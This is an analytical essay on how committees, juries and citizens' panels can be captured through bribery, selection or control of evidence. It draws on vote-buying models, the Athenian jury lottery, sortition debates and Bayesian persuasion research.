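A majority rule protects against both sides when corruption is rare and independent. The formula for widely varying losses is less reassuring, because it assumes that every member has a price. In units of the largest loss a member could suffer, an opponent who needs seven refusals pays about 1.60, and a supporter who needs six approvals pays about 1.35. When one refusal is enough to block, the opponent pays only 0.38, and the supporter pays 12, about nine times as much as under the majority rule.

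For a body that guards against irreversible mistakes, a threshold between these extremes looks attractive. Requiring three refusals instead of one to block a proposal cuts the opponent's chance from 46% to 2%, and the supporter still needs ten members. The designer could instead keep the single refusal but have a fresh panel of 12 reconsider the proposal. An opponent would then need a corruptible member on both panels, and the chance of that is about 21%. The designer would have to limit the number of reconsiderations, or a persistent sponsor could keep trying until it found a favourable panel.

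The tiny probabilities in the table depend heavily on the assumption that each member's corruptibility is independent of the others'. Suppose that in one body out of a hundred, the members share an employer or a recruiter who leaves each with a 50% chance of being corruptible. In the other 99, the chance is slightly below 5%, so the average stays the same. The chance that at least seven members are corruptible rises from 5 in 10 million to about 4 in 1,000, nearly 8,000 times higher. A designer relying on a high threshold should worry more about what the members have in common than about the average member's honesty.

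High thresholds have drawbacks even when nobody is corrupt. Louis-Sidois and Musolff cite work by the economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who found that unanimity makes it harder for a group to combine what its members know. A member who is confused or has an unusual view has the same blocking power as one who has been bribed.

### Letting members change the rule

Dal Bó considers letting members tighten their own voting rule after they hear the buyer's offers. They first vote in secret on whether to require unanimity, then vote openly on the project under the resulting rule. If the buyer has offered the three neighbours only pennies and rewards for decisive votes, they do best to switch to unanimity, which makes each of them decisive and lets them refuse the sale.

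The price of capture depends on how many neighbours must vote for the switch to unanimity. If all three must, the buyer can block it by fully compensating one of them, at a cost of θ. If two must, she has to compensate two, at a cost of 2θ. If any one neighbour can demand unanimity, she has to compensate all three, at a cost of at least 3θ, so she will buy the land only if it is worth more to her than the neighbours lose in total.

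But if any member can demand unanimity, any member can block a proposal by demanding it and then voting no. Dal Bó concedes that this would make a real committee with mixed preferences quite ineffective. An opponent of the proposal could also block it by bribing a single member. A designer could reduce that danger by requiring several members to ask for the stricter rule, and by making that rule a moderate supermajority instead of unanimity.

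Dal Bó sees an informal version of this option in the American Congress. The Speaker of the House can send a bill through one committee or two, and each extra committee that can stop the bill effectively raises the support it needs. He also shows that unanimity is unnecessary if some members will refuse any bribe. If three of 12 members are incorruptible and oppose a bad project, a threshold of nine approvals lets each of the other nine members block it.

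### Secret votes and answerable members

No court will enforce a contract to sell a vote, so a buyer needs another way to check that a member voted as agreed. A secret ballot makes this much harder. In the neighbours' case, secrecy rules out payments for decisive votes and raises the developer's cost from almost nothing to slightly more than 2θ.

A secret ballot does not end bribery, because the developer can still see whether the sale went through. She can promise two neighbours slightly more than θ each if the sale succeeds, without knowing how either voted. This costs practically the same as paying for individual votes. By Dal Bó's reckoning, secrecy therefore hurts a buyer who would use decisive-vote deals but makes no difference to one who would use simple bribes.

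The voting rule can also reveal how members voted. If one refusal stops a proposal and the proposal passes, everyone knows that every member approved it. A published tally of 12 to 0 reveals just as much under any rule. Even a divided tally can help a buyer, who can tie payments to the number of yes votes. Dal Bó shows that in bodies of more than three members, such payments can in principle bring the buyer's cost back almost to zero. This would work only if members knew all the offers and reasoned very carefully, so the danger is remote, but a body can avoid it by announcing only the decision.

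The case for open voting is that members may have to answer for their votes. A legislator who votes for a project that harms her district may lose the next election, even if her vote made no difference. Dal Bó writes η for what a member loses simply by voting yes, whatever the outcome. This can represent the loss of a seat, a damaged reputation or a bad conscience. The cost of capturing the three-member body with open votes becomes

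min{2(η + θ), 3η}.

The buyer picks the cheaper of two plans. She can fully compensate two members for both losses, η and θ, which costs 2(η + θ). Or she can pay all three members η each to vote yes and promise each an extra θ if her vote is decisive. All three then vote yes, so no single vote is decisive and the buyer pays only 3η.

Suppose θ is 10. If η is 1, the buyer pays 3, because members care a great deal about the outcome but little about their individual votes. If η is 30, she pays 80. When η is more than twice θ, the decisive-vote deal no longer saves her anything.

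Dal Bó assumes that under secret voting the public will replace every member after a bad decision, because it cannot tell who was responsible. Each member then loses η if the project passes, and capture costs 2(η + θ). With θ at 10, that is 22 when η is 1 and 80 when η is 30. In his model, open voting therefore never makes a single capture more expensive than secret voting does. Its advantage is that the public can remove the members who voted badly and keep the honest ones, which should improve the body over time.

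A body that meets once gains nothing from this gradual improvement. Citizens chosen by lot to decide a single question have no seat to lose and represent only themselves, so they resemble voters in a general election, for whom Dal Bó recommends secrecy. The case for open voting is stronger for a regulatory board whose members serve for years, if someone well informed is watching. If the public misunderstands the question, or the people who control reappointment want the wrong decision, open voting penalizes honest members.

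Dal Bó uses this to interpret how central bank practices differed at the time he wrote. The Bank of England and the American Federal Reserve published their votes, while the European Central Bank, whose members might face pressure to favour their home countries, kept its votes secret. The pattern fits his argument, but comparing a handful of banks with different histories cannot test it.

Publishing the votes after several years would let historians and future appointing bodies judge the members. But a patient vote buyer with a reputation for paying could promise to pay on publication, so the delay makes vote buying harder but doesn't prevent it.

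### When rivals are also paying

The discussion so far has assumed that only one side offers money. In *Buying Supermajorities*, Groseclose and Snyder (1996) add a rival who can try to win members back after the first buyer has made all her offers. They find that the first buyer may then spend less by bribing more members than she needs.

The merger board of 15 shows why. Suppose that the members do not care about the merger and vote for whoever offers more, and that a competitor will spend up to $1 million to stop it. If the merging firms pay exactly eight members, the competitor needs to win back only one, so the firms must offer each of the eight $1 million, or $8 million in all. If they pay nine, the competitor must win back two, so $500,000 each is enough and the total falls to $4.5 million. If they pay all 15, the competitor must win back eight, so the firms need to offer only $125,000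 each, or $1.875 million in all.

Extra bribes help here because they make the competitor's counterattack more expensive. This advantage does not depend on decisive votes, since these members do not care what the board decides. If some members strongly dislike the merger, the firms must compensate them as well, and may do better to leave them out.

Banks (2000), in *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, showed that one of Groseclose and Snyder's conditions for a bare majority to be cheapest was wrong. In *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions*, Groseclose and Snyder (2000) accepted the error and repaired the result by also assuming that the winning buyer does not bribe every member of her coalition. The calculation for the merger board does not depend on the incorrect condition.

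The merging firms could have bought these indifferent members for almost nothing without the competitor, but now they must spend nearly twice its budget. Households that would each lose $20 from the merger are unlikely to organise such a counteroffer, so competition will give little protection to a body whose decisions set a concentrated interest against a scattered one. Dal Bó notes that cheap capture can survive if entering the contest costs a rival even a small amount, so a designer cannot assume that it will attract rivals.

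Enlarging the body adds little here. With 151 members and a simple majority, the same calculation gives a total of $1.99 million, barely more than for 15 members. Morgan and Várdy (2011), in *On the buyability of voting bodies*, show that larger bodies can be easier to buy than smaller ones when interest groups compete, although the opposite holds when there is only one buyer. They also find that a secret ballot, which forces buyers to pay for outcomes instead of votes, works well against competing buyers but much less well against a single one. The paper's working version adds that bodies are at particular risk when buyers can tie payments to both individual votes and vote shares, which is another reason to publish neither.

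### Deliberation and conscience

In all of these models, the members know what they want before they meet, and the buyer can change only what they are paid. But members of a deliberative body may change their minds as they listen to one another. If one bought member can sway six honest colleagues, a threshold of seven offers much less protection than the table of probabilities suggests.

Deliberation can also expose the buyer. In the models, the buyer does best by making offers to most or all of the members, but each extra offer adds a chance that someone will report her. If each member independently has a 20% chance of reporting a bribe, the risk of exposure is 79% when she approaches seven members and 93% when she approaches all 12. The plan with the cheapest bribes may therefore be her worst option once she counts the penalty for discovery. This problem largely disappears if her offers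 are legal, such as grants, donations or vague prospects of future work, because members may see nothing to report.

Talk is more useful to members than Dal Bó's result might suggest. He shows that a promise to vote no will not hold against a bribe that makes voting yes more profitable. But members who meet every day can also compare the offers they have received, tell the chair and ask for the vote to be postponed.

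The models account for conscience only in a limited way. Dal Bó's η can include the discomfort of voting for something wrong, but the buyer can still offer enough to outweigh it. He notes that a moral objection to accepting any offer would need separate treatment. Some people refuse any offer, and a designer who could identify them would need fewer other protections. Some members who would never take money can still be sincerely persuaded by a one-sided case, and then the interest doesn't need to enforce a bargain or see how they voted.

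## Choosing the members and the moment at which they become known

No test reliably identifies people who would refuse every bribe, but some ways of choosing members give outside interests fewer ways to influence them. If a minister appoints a five-member board that licenses quarries, a quarry company that wants a friendly board has only one person to win over. Members who hope for a second term have a reason to please the minister, and those who don't may be thinking about their next job, which the industry can supply. Ruling out second terms removes the hope of reappointment but means members need their next job sooner. The minister will also tend to appoint engineers, geologists and former officials, many of whom have trained or worked with the people whose applications they will judge.

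If voters elect the board, the company can pay for campaigns. *Constituency Juries* (2025), which proposes panels of citizens to supervise members of parliament, cites research showing that elections favour candidates who are wealthy or willing to court wealthy supporters. A member who wants to keep her seat will need those supporters again. Voters can also remove her if they dislike her record, which is a real check on a mayor, but few people would follow a quarry board closely enough to use it.

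Bagg argues that sortition deals with all these problems. Lobbying can't influence a random draw, and he thinks the lottery's simplicity and openness make cheating unusually hard. Members with no career in public office don't have to protect their chances of promotion. They also don't share the political class's habits of mind, which he thinks persist even when that class is drawn from varied backgrounds. Career politicians know more than ordinary people, but their opinions are more central to their identity, so new information is less likely to change their minds.

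Bagg borrows a more general point from the political theorist Peter Stone. Any procedure that lets good reasons influence a choice also lets in bad ones. A minister who can pick the most competent candidate can also pick the most obedient, while a lottery ignores both qualities. A lottery therefore makes sense only where keeping out the bad reasons is worth more than losing the good ones. Even a dozen people chosen at random can prevent a company from choosing its own judges, so the body doesn't have to mirror the population. Bagg says that an accurate sample of a large and diverse country would typically need thousands of people.

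The claim about careers is the weakest part of this argument. A citizen who returns to her old job has no official contacts to sell, but the quarry company could still hire her son a year later. The draw can also pick someone who already has a stake in the decision. If one adult in 50 depends on quarrying for a living, a panel of 12 has about a 22% chance of including at least one of them. The designer can exclude such people, but whoever decides whom to exclude gains some influence over the membership. The rules for exclusion should therefore be set before the draw.

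A lottery among volunteers is weaker still. In *Debating Sortition* (Hennig, Lafont and colleagues, 2023), the edited transcript of a panel discussion, Brett Hennig describes how his organisation recruits citizens' assemblies. It might send 10,000 invitations, find that highly educated people are far more likely to reply, and hold a second draw that corrects for age, gender, location and similar traits. The second draw does not correct for people who accept because they already want a particular result.

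Suppose that 2% of those invited belong to a movement that urges its followers to accept, and that half of them do, while 5% of everyone else accepts. Followers then make up 17% of the volunteers. A panel of 12 drawn from these volunteers has about a one-in-three chance of including at least three followers, compared with under 0.2% if followers accepted at the same rate as everyone else. If three refusals can stop a proposal, the movement has a good chance of a veto without bribing anyone. Organisers can balance the panel by opinion as well, but followers can lie about their opinions. Compulsory service, which Bagg favours, prevents this because followers can no longer volunteer at a higher rate than everyone else.

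### How Athens filled its courts

In the fourth century BC, the Athenians chose jurors for their courts by an elaborate lottery. The *Constitution of the Athenians*, traditionally credited to Aristotle, describes how it worked in about 330 BC. The city kept a list of 6,000 potential jurors, all men over 30. Most courts had 500 jurors, and the most important cases went before 1,000 or 1,500. Smaller private disputes went to 201 or 401.

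On a court day, each juror brought a boxwood ticket bearing his name, his father's name, his home district and a letter that placed him in one of ten sections. At the entrance for his tribe, one of ten in the city, he dropped the ticket into his section's chest. A magistrate shook out one ticket from each chest, and its owner hung the rest of that section's tickets on a bar. Aristotle explains that this man was chosen by lot because someone who always did the job might tamper with the result.

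The bars formed the columns of allotment machines, a few of which survive. Each machine had five columns, so every row held tickets from five different sections. The magistrate then drew a black or white die for each row. A white die put all five men on a jury, and a black die sent them home. Friends from the same section were never in the same row, so one die could not put them on a jury together.

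The men chosen as jurors still didn't know which case they would hear. Each drew a counter with a letter that stood for one of the day's courts, and the magistrate put the juror's ticket in that court's chest. An attendant gave the juror a staff in the colour painted above the court's door, so that if he slipped into another court he would be carrying the wrong colour. Aristotle says the purpose was to stop anyone from filling a court with the jurors he wanted.

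Lotteries also assigned roles within each court. Once the courts were full, a separate draw decided which magistrate would preside over each one, and another picked one juror to time the speeches with a water clock and four to count the votes. A modern body could copy this protection by drawing its clerks and facilitators by lot from a larger group shortly before it meets.

Jurors voted as soon as the speeches were over. Each received two bronze ballots, one with a pierced stem for the plaintiff and one with a solid stem for the defendant. He hid the stems with his hand and dropped the ballot he wanted counted into a bronze urn and the other into a wooden one. Aristotle mentions no discussion among the jurors, so the jury was closer to a secret poll of people who had heard both sides than to a deliberative body.

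Buying a verdict in advance would have been very hard. If all 6,000 men turned up, each had a one in 12 chance of sitting on a particular jury of 500. To get ten bribed men onto that jury, a defendant would have needed to bribe about 120, and ten votes would change the verdict only in a close case.

### Anytus and the reforms

An earlier system was easier to manipulate. In the fifth century BC, potential jurors queued at the courts and took their seats in order of arrival, so a defendant could tell his friends to come early. Aristotle reports that a general named Anytus was the first man to bribe a jury. Anytus was tried for losing the fortress of Pylos, in about 409 BC, and escaped conviction. Aristotle says the bribery began after Pericles introduced pay for jurors, and mentions critics who blamed the pay for lowering the quality of juries.

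The dates don't establish whether Athens invented the lottery in response to Anytus. Conover, in *Rethinking Anti-Corruption Reforms* (2014), dates the practice of assigning jurors to courts on the day of trial to some time between 420 and 380 BC, so it may have begun before Anytus's bribery. He dates the allotment machines to between 380 and 370, at least a generation after the trial. Carawan (2015), in *Praxagora's Court Reform and the Kleroteria*, suggests a simpler version in the 390s, in which machines selected jurors once a year and officials matched sections to courts each day.

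Conover attributes the reforms to repeated fears that particular people had corrupted the courts. He gives Anytus as the most notorious example but does not claim that Anytus's trial caused the reforms. The procedure may also have had purposes besides preventing bribery. *Praxagora's Court Reform and the Kleroteria* notes that its successive layers of chance seem redundant. Conover discusses the classicist Victor Bers's view that the ceremony was meant to reassure people who were not serving that the jurors were honest and numerous enough. Conover himself puts more weight on how it affected the jurors, by separating them from their friends and reminding them of their authority.

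Nobody can measure how much bribery the lottery prevented. Conover finds no recorded use of the city's special prosecutions for judicial bribery, which might mean that the crime was rare or hard to prove. People still suspected corruption decades after Athens introduced the machines. In 346 BC, the city re-registered all its citizens because people feared that resident foreigners had got onto the rolls through corrupt trials.

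Aristotle also records a change that allows a rough comparison between a standing body and a jury chosen for the day. The Council of Five Hundred, whose members served for a year, used to judge the plans for public buildings and award the contract for the robe of the goddess Athena. The Athenians came to think the Council showed favouritism, so they gave the work to a jury.

Members of both bodies were chosen by lot, so the Athenians must have seen some other difference between them. One possibility is that a contractor had months to cultivate the councillors but only hours to find the jurors. Another is that someone had corrupted the Council's draw. The demes, or local districts, still ran that draw, and Aristotle says they had sold other offices that were supposed to be filled by lot. He doesn't say which explanation is right, or whether the juries did any better.

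### Why Bagg wants juries and not legislatures

Most modern supporters of sortition want citizens chosen by lot to write laws, or at least to vote on them. Bagg thinks this would let outside influence back in. A chamber that sets the hospital budget must know what else the money could buy, whether taxes can rise and how the choice affects dozens of other laws. He thinks even the most gifted people would need years of training to form independent views on everything a legislature considers.

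Bagg expects that members who served for years would form factions, build careers and absorb the assumptions of the people around them, becoming much like the politicians they replaced. Members who served short terms would depend on whoever explained the issues to them. Giving each chamber a single topic would reduce what its members had to learn, but someone would still have to divide up the topics and decide which deserved the most money. Bagg suspects that these may be the most consequential decisions of all, and that staff would make them behind the scenes.

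Bagg thinks a chamber that could only approve or reject laws from an elected parliament would be an improvement, because the parties would at least argue about the agenda in public. But its members would still have to judge the overall wisdom of laws in many fields, and he expects them to take their cues from the parties. He therefore thinks a body limited to a veto must also be limited to a narrow question.

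His alternative is the short-lived citizen oversight jury, which would decide only whether officials had favoured a private interest over the public interest. The standard of proof would vary with the case. For a defence contract, challengers might have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the winning firm had manipulated the officials, and the law might define the public interest as getting the service at the lowest cost. For a large merger, they might only have to show some harm to the public, without proving that the firms intended it.

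A review could begin when an outside group with the right to appeal lodged a complaint, or automatically for any contract above a certain value. Bagg thinks an advocate on each side would make the jurors less dependent on staff, because open partisans would provide most of the information and nobody could hide an interest by claiming to be neutral.

Bagg also thinks it is easier to recognise a violation of the public interest than to say what the public interest is. People may disagree about how best to auction radio frequencies but can agree that a telecommunications company should not bribe the auctioneer. This argument works well for bribery but less well for the merger jury, because Bagg would allow the law to count any dangerous concentration of power as a harm. Jurors would then have to decide how much power is dangerous, which is close to the open-ended judgement he wanted to spare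 them.

### Experience, accountability and dependence on staff

The oldest objection to giving ordinary people this kind of power is that they are not competent to use it. Elstub and Khoban, in *Citizens' assemblies* (2023), trace it to Plato. The economist Joseph Schumpeter argued that people choose sensibly when they shop because they bear the consequences, but have little reason to inform themselves about policies that barely affect them. Elstub and Khoban reply that citizens in well-run assemblies have reached informed and coherent views on complex issues, and that members with real influence have more reason to make the effort. Bagg adds that people exaggerate how badly trial jurors handle expert evidence.

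This is a good answer to Schumpeter, but most assemblies have only advised, so few people had much reason to corrupt them. The philosopher Jason Brennan, one of the critics Elstub and Khoban discuss, accepts that moderated deliberation can work. He worries that parties and interest groups would pressure assemblies that could make decisions, and the success of advisory assemblies does little to settle that worry.

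Cristina Lafont, a philosopher, objects that citizens chosen by lot answer to nobody. In *Debating Sortition*, she describes a system in which a tiny group thinks and decides while everyone else must defer blindly. The public has not authorised the members and cannot remove them. It also cannot assume that they still share its views, because they may have changed their minds while deliberating. She also thinks good decisions achieve little without public support, since people must get vaccinated or change how they travel.

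A low threshold for refusal makes her objection stronger. Suppose 30% of the public dislikes a proposal. A panel of 12 drawn at random will contain at least three of these people about 75% of the time. If three refusals are enough to block the proposal and nobody changes their mind, the panel will usually block something that most people accept, and the public can't vote the panel's members out.

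Bagg's proposal partly answers this. Elected and appointed officials would continue to make policy, and the jurors would review only particular decisions against standards that a legislature had written. Lafont sees a place for assemblies that challenge majority opinion or monitor those in power, as Elstub and Khoban report, but she does not want them to make binding decisions. She would probably object less to a jury that could only send a suspect contract back for review than to one that could cancel it. That would also be a weaker veto, because the officials who review the contract may be the ones the contractor has captured.

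*Constituency Juries* draws on the objection that bears most directly on capture, made by the political scientists Dimitri Landa and Ryan Pevnick. They argue that once citizens chosen by lot could pass binding laws, corporate lobbyists would besiege them with sophisticated inducements. Unlike elected politicians, these citizens could accept such favours without fear of losing the next election, because they would never stand in one. Short terms would not solve the problem, because members would then depend on civil servants instead.

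The philosopher Alexander Guerrero, who would replace elected legislatures with ones chosen by lot, suggests protecting members with high pay and barriers between them and lobbyists. *Constituency Juries* points out that similar measures have a mixed record with elected politicians. Bagg largely agrees with the critics about legislatures, arguing in *Debating Sortition* that powerful interests might influence a small allotted group even more successfully than they influence politicians, because its members have no ties to broader social groups.

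He replies in defense of oversight juries that they would finish before a lobbyist could build a relationship with anyone, and that partisan advocates would replace most of the staff's teaching. The first claim seems right for a case that lasts a few days. The second depends on whether both sides have capable advocates and someone fair decides what evidence to admit. If the contractor hires a famous barrister and the taxpayers get a volunteer, the jurors may rely on the contractor instead of the staff.

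### A day, three months or several years

A longer term usually gives a member more time to learn and an outside interest more time to try to influence her. The table compares the Athenian jury with the panel that *Constituency Juries* proposes and with a council of citizens who serve for several years.

| | One-day jury | Three-month panel | Standing council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to approach known members | Hours | Up to three months | Years |
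| Preparation | Only the speeches | A week of discussion, then monthly hearings | Enough to master a subject |
| Suitable question | Did this official take a bribe? | Has this representative served us well? | Which of these policies is wisest? |
| Main danger | One misleading speech sways many jurors | Favours, or reliance on staff | Careers, factions and familiarity with lobbyists |

The three-month panel would have about 50 members, drawn from one constituency and required to serve. They would question their elected representative every month, and could censure her or force a vote on whether to recall her. Their terms would overlap, so new members could learn from experienced ones without relying entirely on staff. Overlap also disrupts bribery, because some of the members an interest has cultivated will leave before a later vote. But an interest that has won over the experienced members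 can use them to influence each new group.

A standing council suits questions that no one can learn in a week, and its members may eventually know enough to notice when the staff mislead them. The disadvantage is that everyone knows who the members are. Some systems divide the work. In German-speaking Belgium, a standing council sets the agenda for short-lived assemblies.

A designer can also have candidates learn the work before anyone knows which of them will vote, which shortens the time available for targeting the voters. The Athenians did this to some extent, since a man on the jury list could gain experience in many trials and still not know in the morning which case he would hear that day. A modern body could prepare 120 people for several months and wait until the final day to draw the 12 who will vote.

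To have three allies on that panel, an interest would need to win over about 30 of the 120. It could promise to pay only those who were drawn, so the bribes might cost no more than bribing three known members, but it would still have to make 30 offers. If each person has a 20% chance of reporting an offer, the risk of exposure is about 49% when approaching three known members and 99.9% when approaching 30 potential ones.

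This arrangement is expensive, and the 12 would have to finish deliberating in a day or rely on discussions they had held in the larger group. It might still suit a body that must judge something as large as humanity's moral conclusions, because a day's preparation would be far too little. The late draw protects only against influence that someone must buy one person at a time. A slanted briefing would reach all 120 during their months of preparation, so it would influence whichever 12 the lottery picked.

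## Controlling what the members are told

Even if nobody can predict who the members will be, someone still has to tell them about the case. An outside interest that controls what they are told can steer careful members with entirely true evidence, even if the members know why it chose that evidence.

### An investigation designed to convict

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor and a judge. Both know that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He decides which tests to order and whom to question, but he must by law report every result honestly.

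Without an investigation, the judge would acquit everyone, and with a perfect one she would convict only the 30 guilty defendants. The prosecutor can win more convictions with a less precise investigation. For example, phone records might place all 30 guilty defendants near the scene of the crime, along with 30 innocent people who live nearby.

| | Near the scene | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 30 | 0 |
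| Innocent | 30 | 40 |
| Verdict | Convict | Acquit |

The prosecutor orders the phone records but not a DNA test, which would separate the guilty from their neighbours. A defendant who was near the scene has exactly a 50% chance of being guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60 people out of 100, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor chose the phone records to get convictions.

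The prosecutor cannot do better than this. The judge already convicts all the guilty, and adding one more innocent person to the group she convicts would bring the probability of guilt below 50%. In general, if a share *p* of defendants is guilty and the judge requires a probability of guilt of at least *t*, where *t* is higher than *p*, the prosecutor can get at most *p*/*t* of them convicted. Here that is 0.3/0.5, or 60%. If the judge required 90%, he could get only 33% convicted, and the number of innocent people convicted per 100 defendants would fall from 30 to about three. The stricter standard would not free any of the guilty, because he would still want a test that catches them all.

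The judge gains nothing from the investigation, because it replaces 30 mistaken acquittals of the guilty with 30 mistaken convictions of the innocent. Thinking harder about the phone records would not help her, because she needs the test that nobody ordered.

Honest evidence cannot change a rational judge's belief on average. She ends up 50% sure of guilt in 60 of 100 cases and certain of innocence in the other 40, which averages to the 30% she started with. The prosecutor gains by influencing where those beliefs fall relative to the point at which she changes her verdict. If she set a fine in proportion to the probability of guilt, the average fine would be the same whatever he investigated. A veto body usually answers yes or no, so it is exposed to this kind of influence.

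The result assumes that the prosecutor can find a test with exactly the right error rate, but real sponsors rarely can. It also assumes that he cannot hide a test result, but many sponsors can. A company that runs 20 trials of a useless additive, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, has a 64% chance of at least one favourable result. If it submits only that trial, members may have no way of knowing about the other 19.

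### Splitting a majority

With several members, a sponsor can also exploit their disagreements. *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) gives an example with three voters and majority rule. In a hospital version of this example, a region plans to replace three district clinics with one hospital, and each district has a member on the board. Each district is equally likely to get the hospital. The one that gets it will gain 1.1, and the other two will each lose 1.

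Without more information, each member expects to lose 0.3, so all three refuse. If they knew the site, the two losing members would refuse. The sponsor commissions a survey that rules out one district and leaves the other two equally likely. If it rules out district C, the members for A and B each expect to gain 0.05, so they approve. The project passes whichever district the survey rules out, although every member would have been better off, on average, without the survey.

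Requiring all three members to approve defeats this plan. Their gains and losses always add up to −0.9, so no survey can make all three expect to benefit.

Alonso and Câmara prove that under simple majority rule, a sponsor's evidence always leaves a majority of voters no better off than without it, and sometimes worse off. This can happen even if all voters would agree once they knew the facts.

A stricter voting rule can also make the sponsor provide better evidence. Suppose three members all want to approve good proposals and refuse bad ones, but differ in how cautious they are. The first approves a proposal if it is at least 50% likely to be good, the second requires 60%, and the third requires 75%. Only 30 proposals in 100 are good. The sponsor chooses a test that passes all the good proposals and as many bad ones as the rule allows.

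| Approvals needed | Chance of being good that the sponsor must show | Proposals approved | Bad proposals approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60 | 30 |
| 2 | 60% | 50 | 20 |
| 3 | 75% | 40 | 10 |

All 30 good proposals pass under every rule, so even the least cautious member does best under unanimity. Alonso and Câmara find that every voter does best under unanimity whenever voters rank the possible situations in the same order and would agree on the decision if they knew the facts. If voters share only the ranking, and a majority would have refused without evidence, a majority still does at least as well under any supermajority rule as under a simple majority.

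This benefit disappears if the sponsor has no better test to offer, because a stricter rule then only blocks good proposals. A stricter rule also helps an opponent who controls the evidence. Suppose 90 proposals in 100 are good, so that all three members would approve without being told anything. If one refusal blocks a proposal, the opponent only has to make the most cautious member doubtful. It can choose a test that groups the 10 bad proposals with almost 30 good ones, and block nearly 40. If the rule requires two refusals, it can block nearly 25. The designer faces the same tradeoff as with bribery, since a rule that restrains the sponsor strengthens the opponent.

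### Briefing one member to win another

So far, every member has seen the same evidence. In *Consensus building*, Caillaud and Tirole (2007) consider a sponsor who chooses which members receive the full report. The report is honest, and a member who reads it learns whether the project would benefit or harm her, but reading it takes effort.

Suppose a good project is worth 10 to a member, a bad one costs her 10, and reading the report costs her 1. If she cannot read it, she approves when her chance of benefiting is at least 50%. If she can, she reads it when that chance is between 10% and 90%. Below 10% she refuses without reading, and above 90% she approves without reading, because the report is too unlikely to change her decision to be worth the effort. For a gain *G*, a loss *L* and a reading cost *c*, the three thresholds are, in order, *L*/(*G* + *L*), *c*/*G* and 1 − *c*/*L*.

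Now suppose that an engineer and an accountant must both approve a project. The engineer has a 40% chance of benefiting and the accountant a 30% chance, and any project that benefits the accountant also benefits the engineer. If both read the report, the project passes 30% of the time. The sponsor therefore gives the report only to the engineer, who approves in 40 cases out of 100. The accountant benefits in 30 of those 40 cases, so her approval raises his chance of benefiting from 30% to 75%. He then approves without reading the report, and the project passes 40% of the time.

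Caillaud and Tirole call this a persuasion cascade. If the accountant had decided alone, the sponsor would have had to let him read the report, and the project would have passed only 30% of the time. Adding a second person with a veto made approval more likely. The effect can be larger. An accountant with an 8% chance of benefiting would refuse every project if he decided alone. But if an engineer with a 15% chance reads the report and approves, the accountant's chance rises to 53% and he approves too.

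In the original example, the accountant gains 2 on average by following the engineer, but he would gain 2.6 if he also read the report whenever she approved. A rule requiring every member to receive the full file would help him, and the sponsor has good reason to avoid such a rule.

To start a cascade, the sponsor needs a member who is likely to approve but doubtful enough to check, rather than its keenest supporter. If the engineer were 95% sure of benefiting, she would not bother to read the report, and the accountant would learn nothing from her approval. A designer who watches for private briefings should therefore pay particular attention to respected moderates.

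Cascades also depend on members having similar interests. If the engineer's benefit had nothing to do with the accountant's, her approval would not reassure him, and the sponsor would have to convince each of them separately. This is another reason to choose members who have little in common.

A sponsor who keeps members uncertain about who has read the report can do even better. Suppose two members each have a 40% chance of benefiting, and learning that one benefits raises the other's chance to 75%. The sponsor usually gives the report to one member in secret, but sometimes gives it to neither. A member without the report assumes her colleague probably has it. By the model's equations, the sponsor can give it to neither a third of the time, even if both members know this. The project's chance of passing then rises from 40% to 60%.

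Caillaud and Tirole point out that this works only if the members do not talk before they vote, because otherwise they can ask each other who has read the report. Deliberation would not stop the ordinary cascade, because the engineer sincerely supports the project and has no reason to urge the accountant to check it.

### Too much to read

American agencies generally have to consider the comments they receive on a proposed regulation, and a court may overturn the regulation if they ignored an important one. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, argues that this encourages interested parties to submit as much as they can, since they lose nothing by being long-winded. She uses the term information capture for a party gaining control over a decision through the volume and complexity of what it submits. Groups with fewer experts cannot keep up, so they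 drop out. The officials then depend on the people who understand the material best, who often work for the firms that supplied it.

A small body can face an enormous amount of reading. A member who reads one page every two minutes would need about 33 forty-hour weeks to finish a 40,000-page file.

In Caillaud and Tirole's model, whether a sponsor gains from a longer report depends on how likely the member is to benefit from the project. Suppose she has a 60% chance of benefiting. If reading the report takes 1 unit of effort, she reads it and approves 60% of the time. If the sponsor makes the report so long that reading it takes 4.5 units, she approves without reading, and the project always passes. A member with a 40% chance would also read the short report, and would approve 40% of the time, but she would refuse the long one without reading it.

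A large volume of documents therefore helps whichever side wins when nobody reads them. If a merger goes ahead by default at a deadline, it helps the merging firms. If the members are doubtful and must actively approve the merger, the firms should want a short, clear report, and a competitor might submit thousands of pages of objections.

A limit on the length of submissions gives members less to read, but it also increases the influence of whoever writes the summary. An awkward fact that is hard to find in a 40,000-page file may not appear at all in a 20-page summary.

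### Who chooses the experts

The permanent citizens' dialogue in German-speaking Belgium (Ostbelgien) is unusual because its designers thought about manipulation from the start. *What about elite manipulation in deliberative mini-publics?* (Junius, 2025) draws on interviews from spring 2023 about where powerful groups could interfere. The 17 interviewees were a convenience sample of two of the designers, four members of the Citizens' Council, ten members of the dialogue's assemblies and one parliamentary official. The interviews can reveal weak points but not how often anyone has exploited them, and the assemblies only advise parliament.

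On paper, several bodies share control over the briefing. The Council consists of 24 former assembly members, who serve 18 months. It sets each assembly's question by a two-thirds majority and appoints the experts and the facilitator. A small secretariat of civil servants is supposed to provide administrative support. An assembly of 25 to 50 citizens then deliberates, and parliament must give public reasons if it rejects a recommendation.

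In practice, the secretariat draws up a list of experts, and the Council has always accepted it. The Council meets once a month, and its members receive only a small payment. One member told Junius that the Council would find it very hard to detect if the secretariat manipulated the selection. The parliamentary official felt uneasy about how much subtle power the secretariat held. Junius found no sign of bad intentions. The Council members had neither the time nor the experience to draw up the list themselves.

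The official also said the organisers often struggle to find suitable experts and are reluctant to ask much of those who agree to come. They rely mostly on experts from Germany who have no stake in the region, and they hope the facilitator will make up for any bias. But each assembly has only one facilitator, a private consultant, and Junius cites experiments showing that facilitators can subtly steer a discussion.

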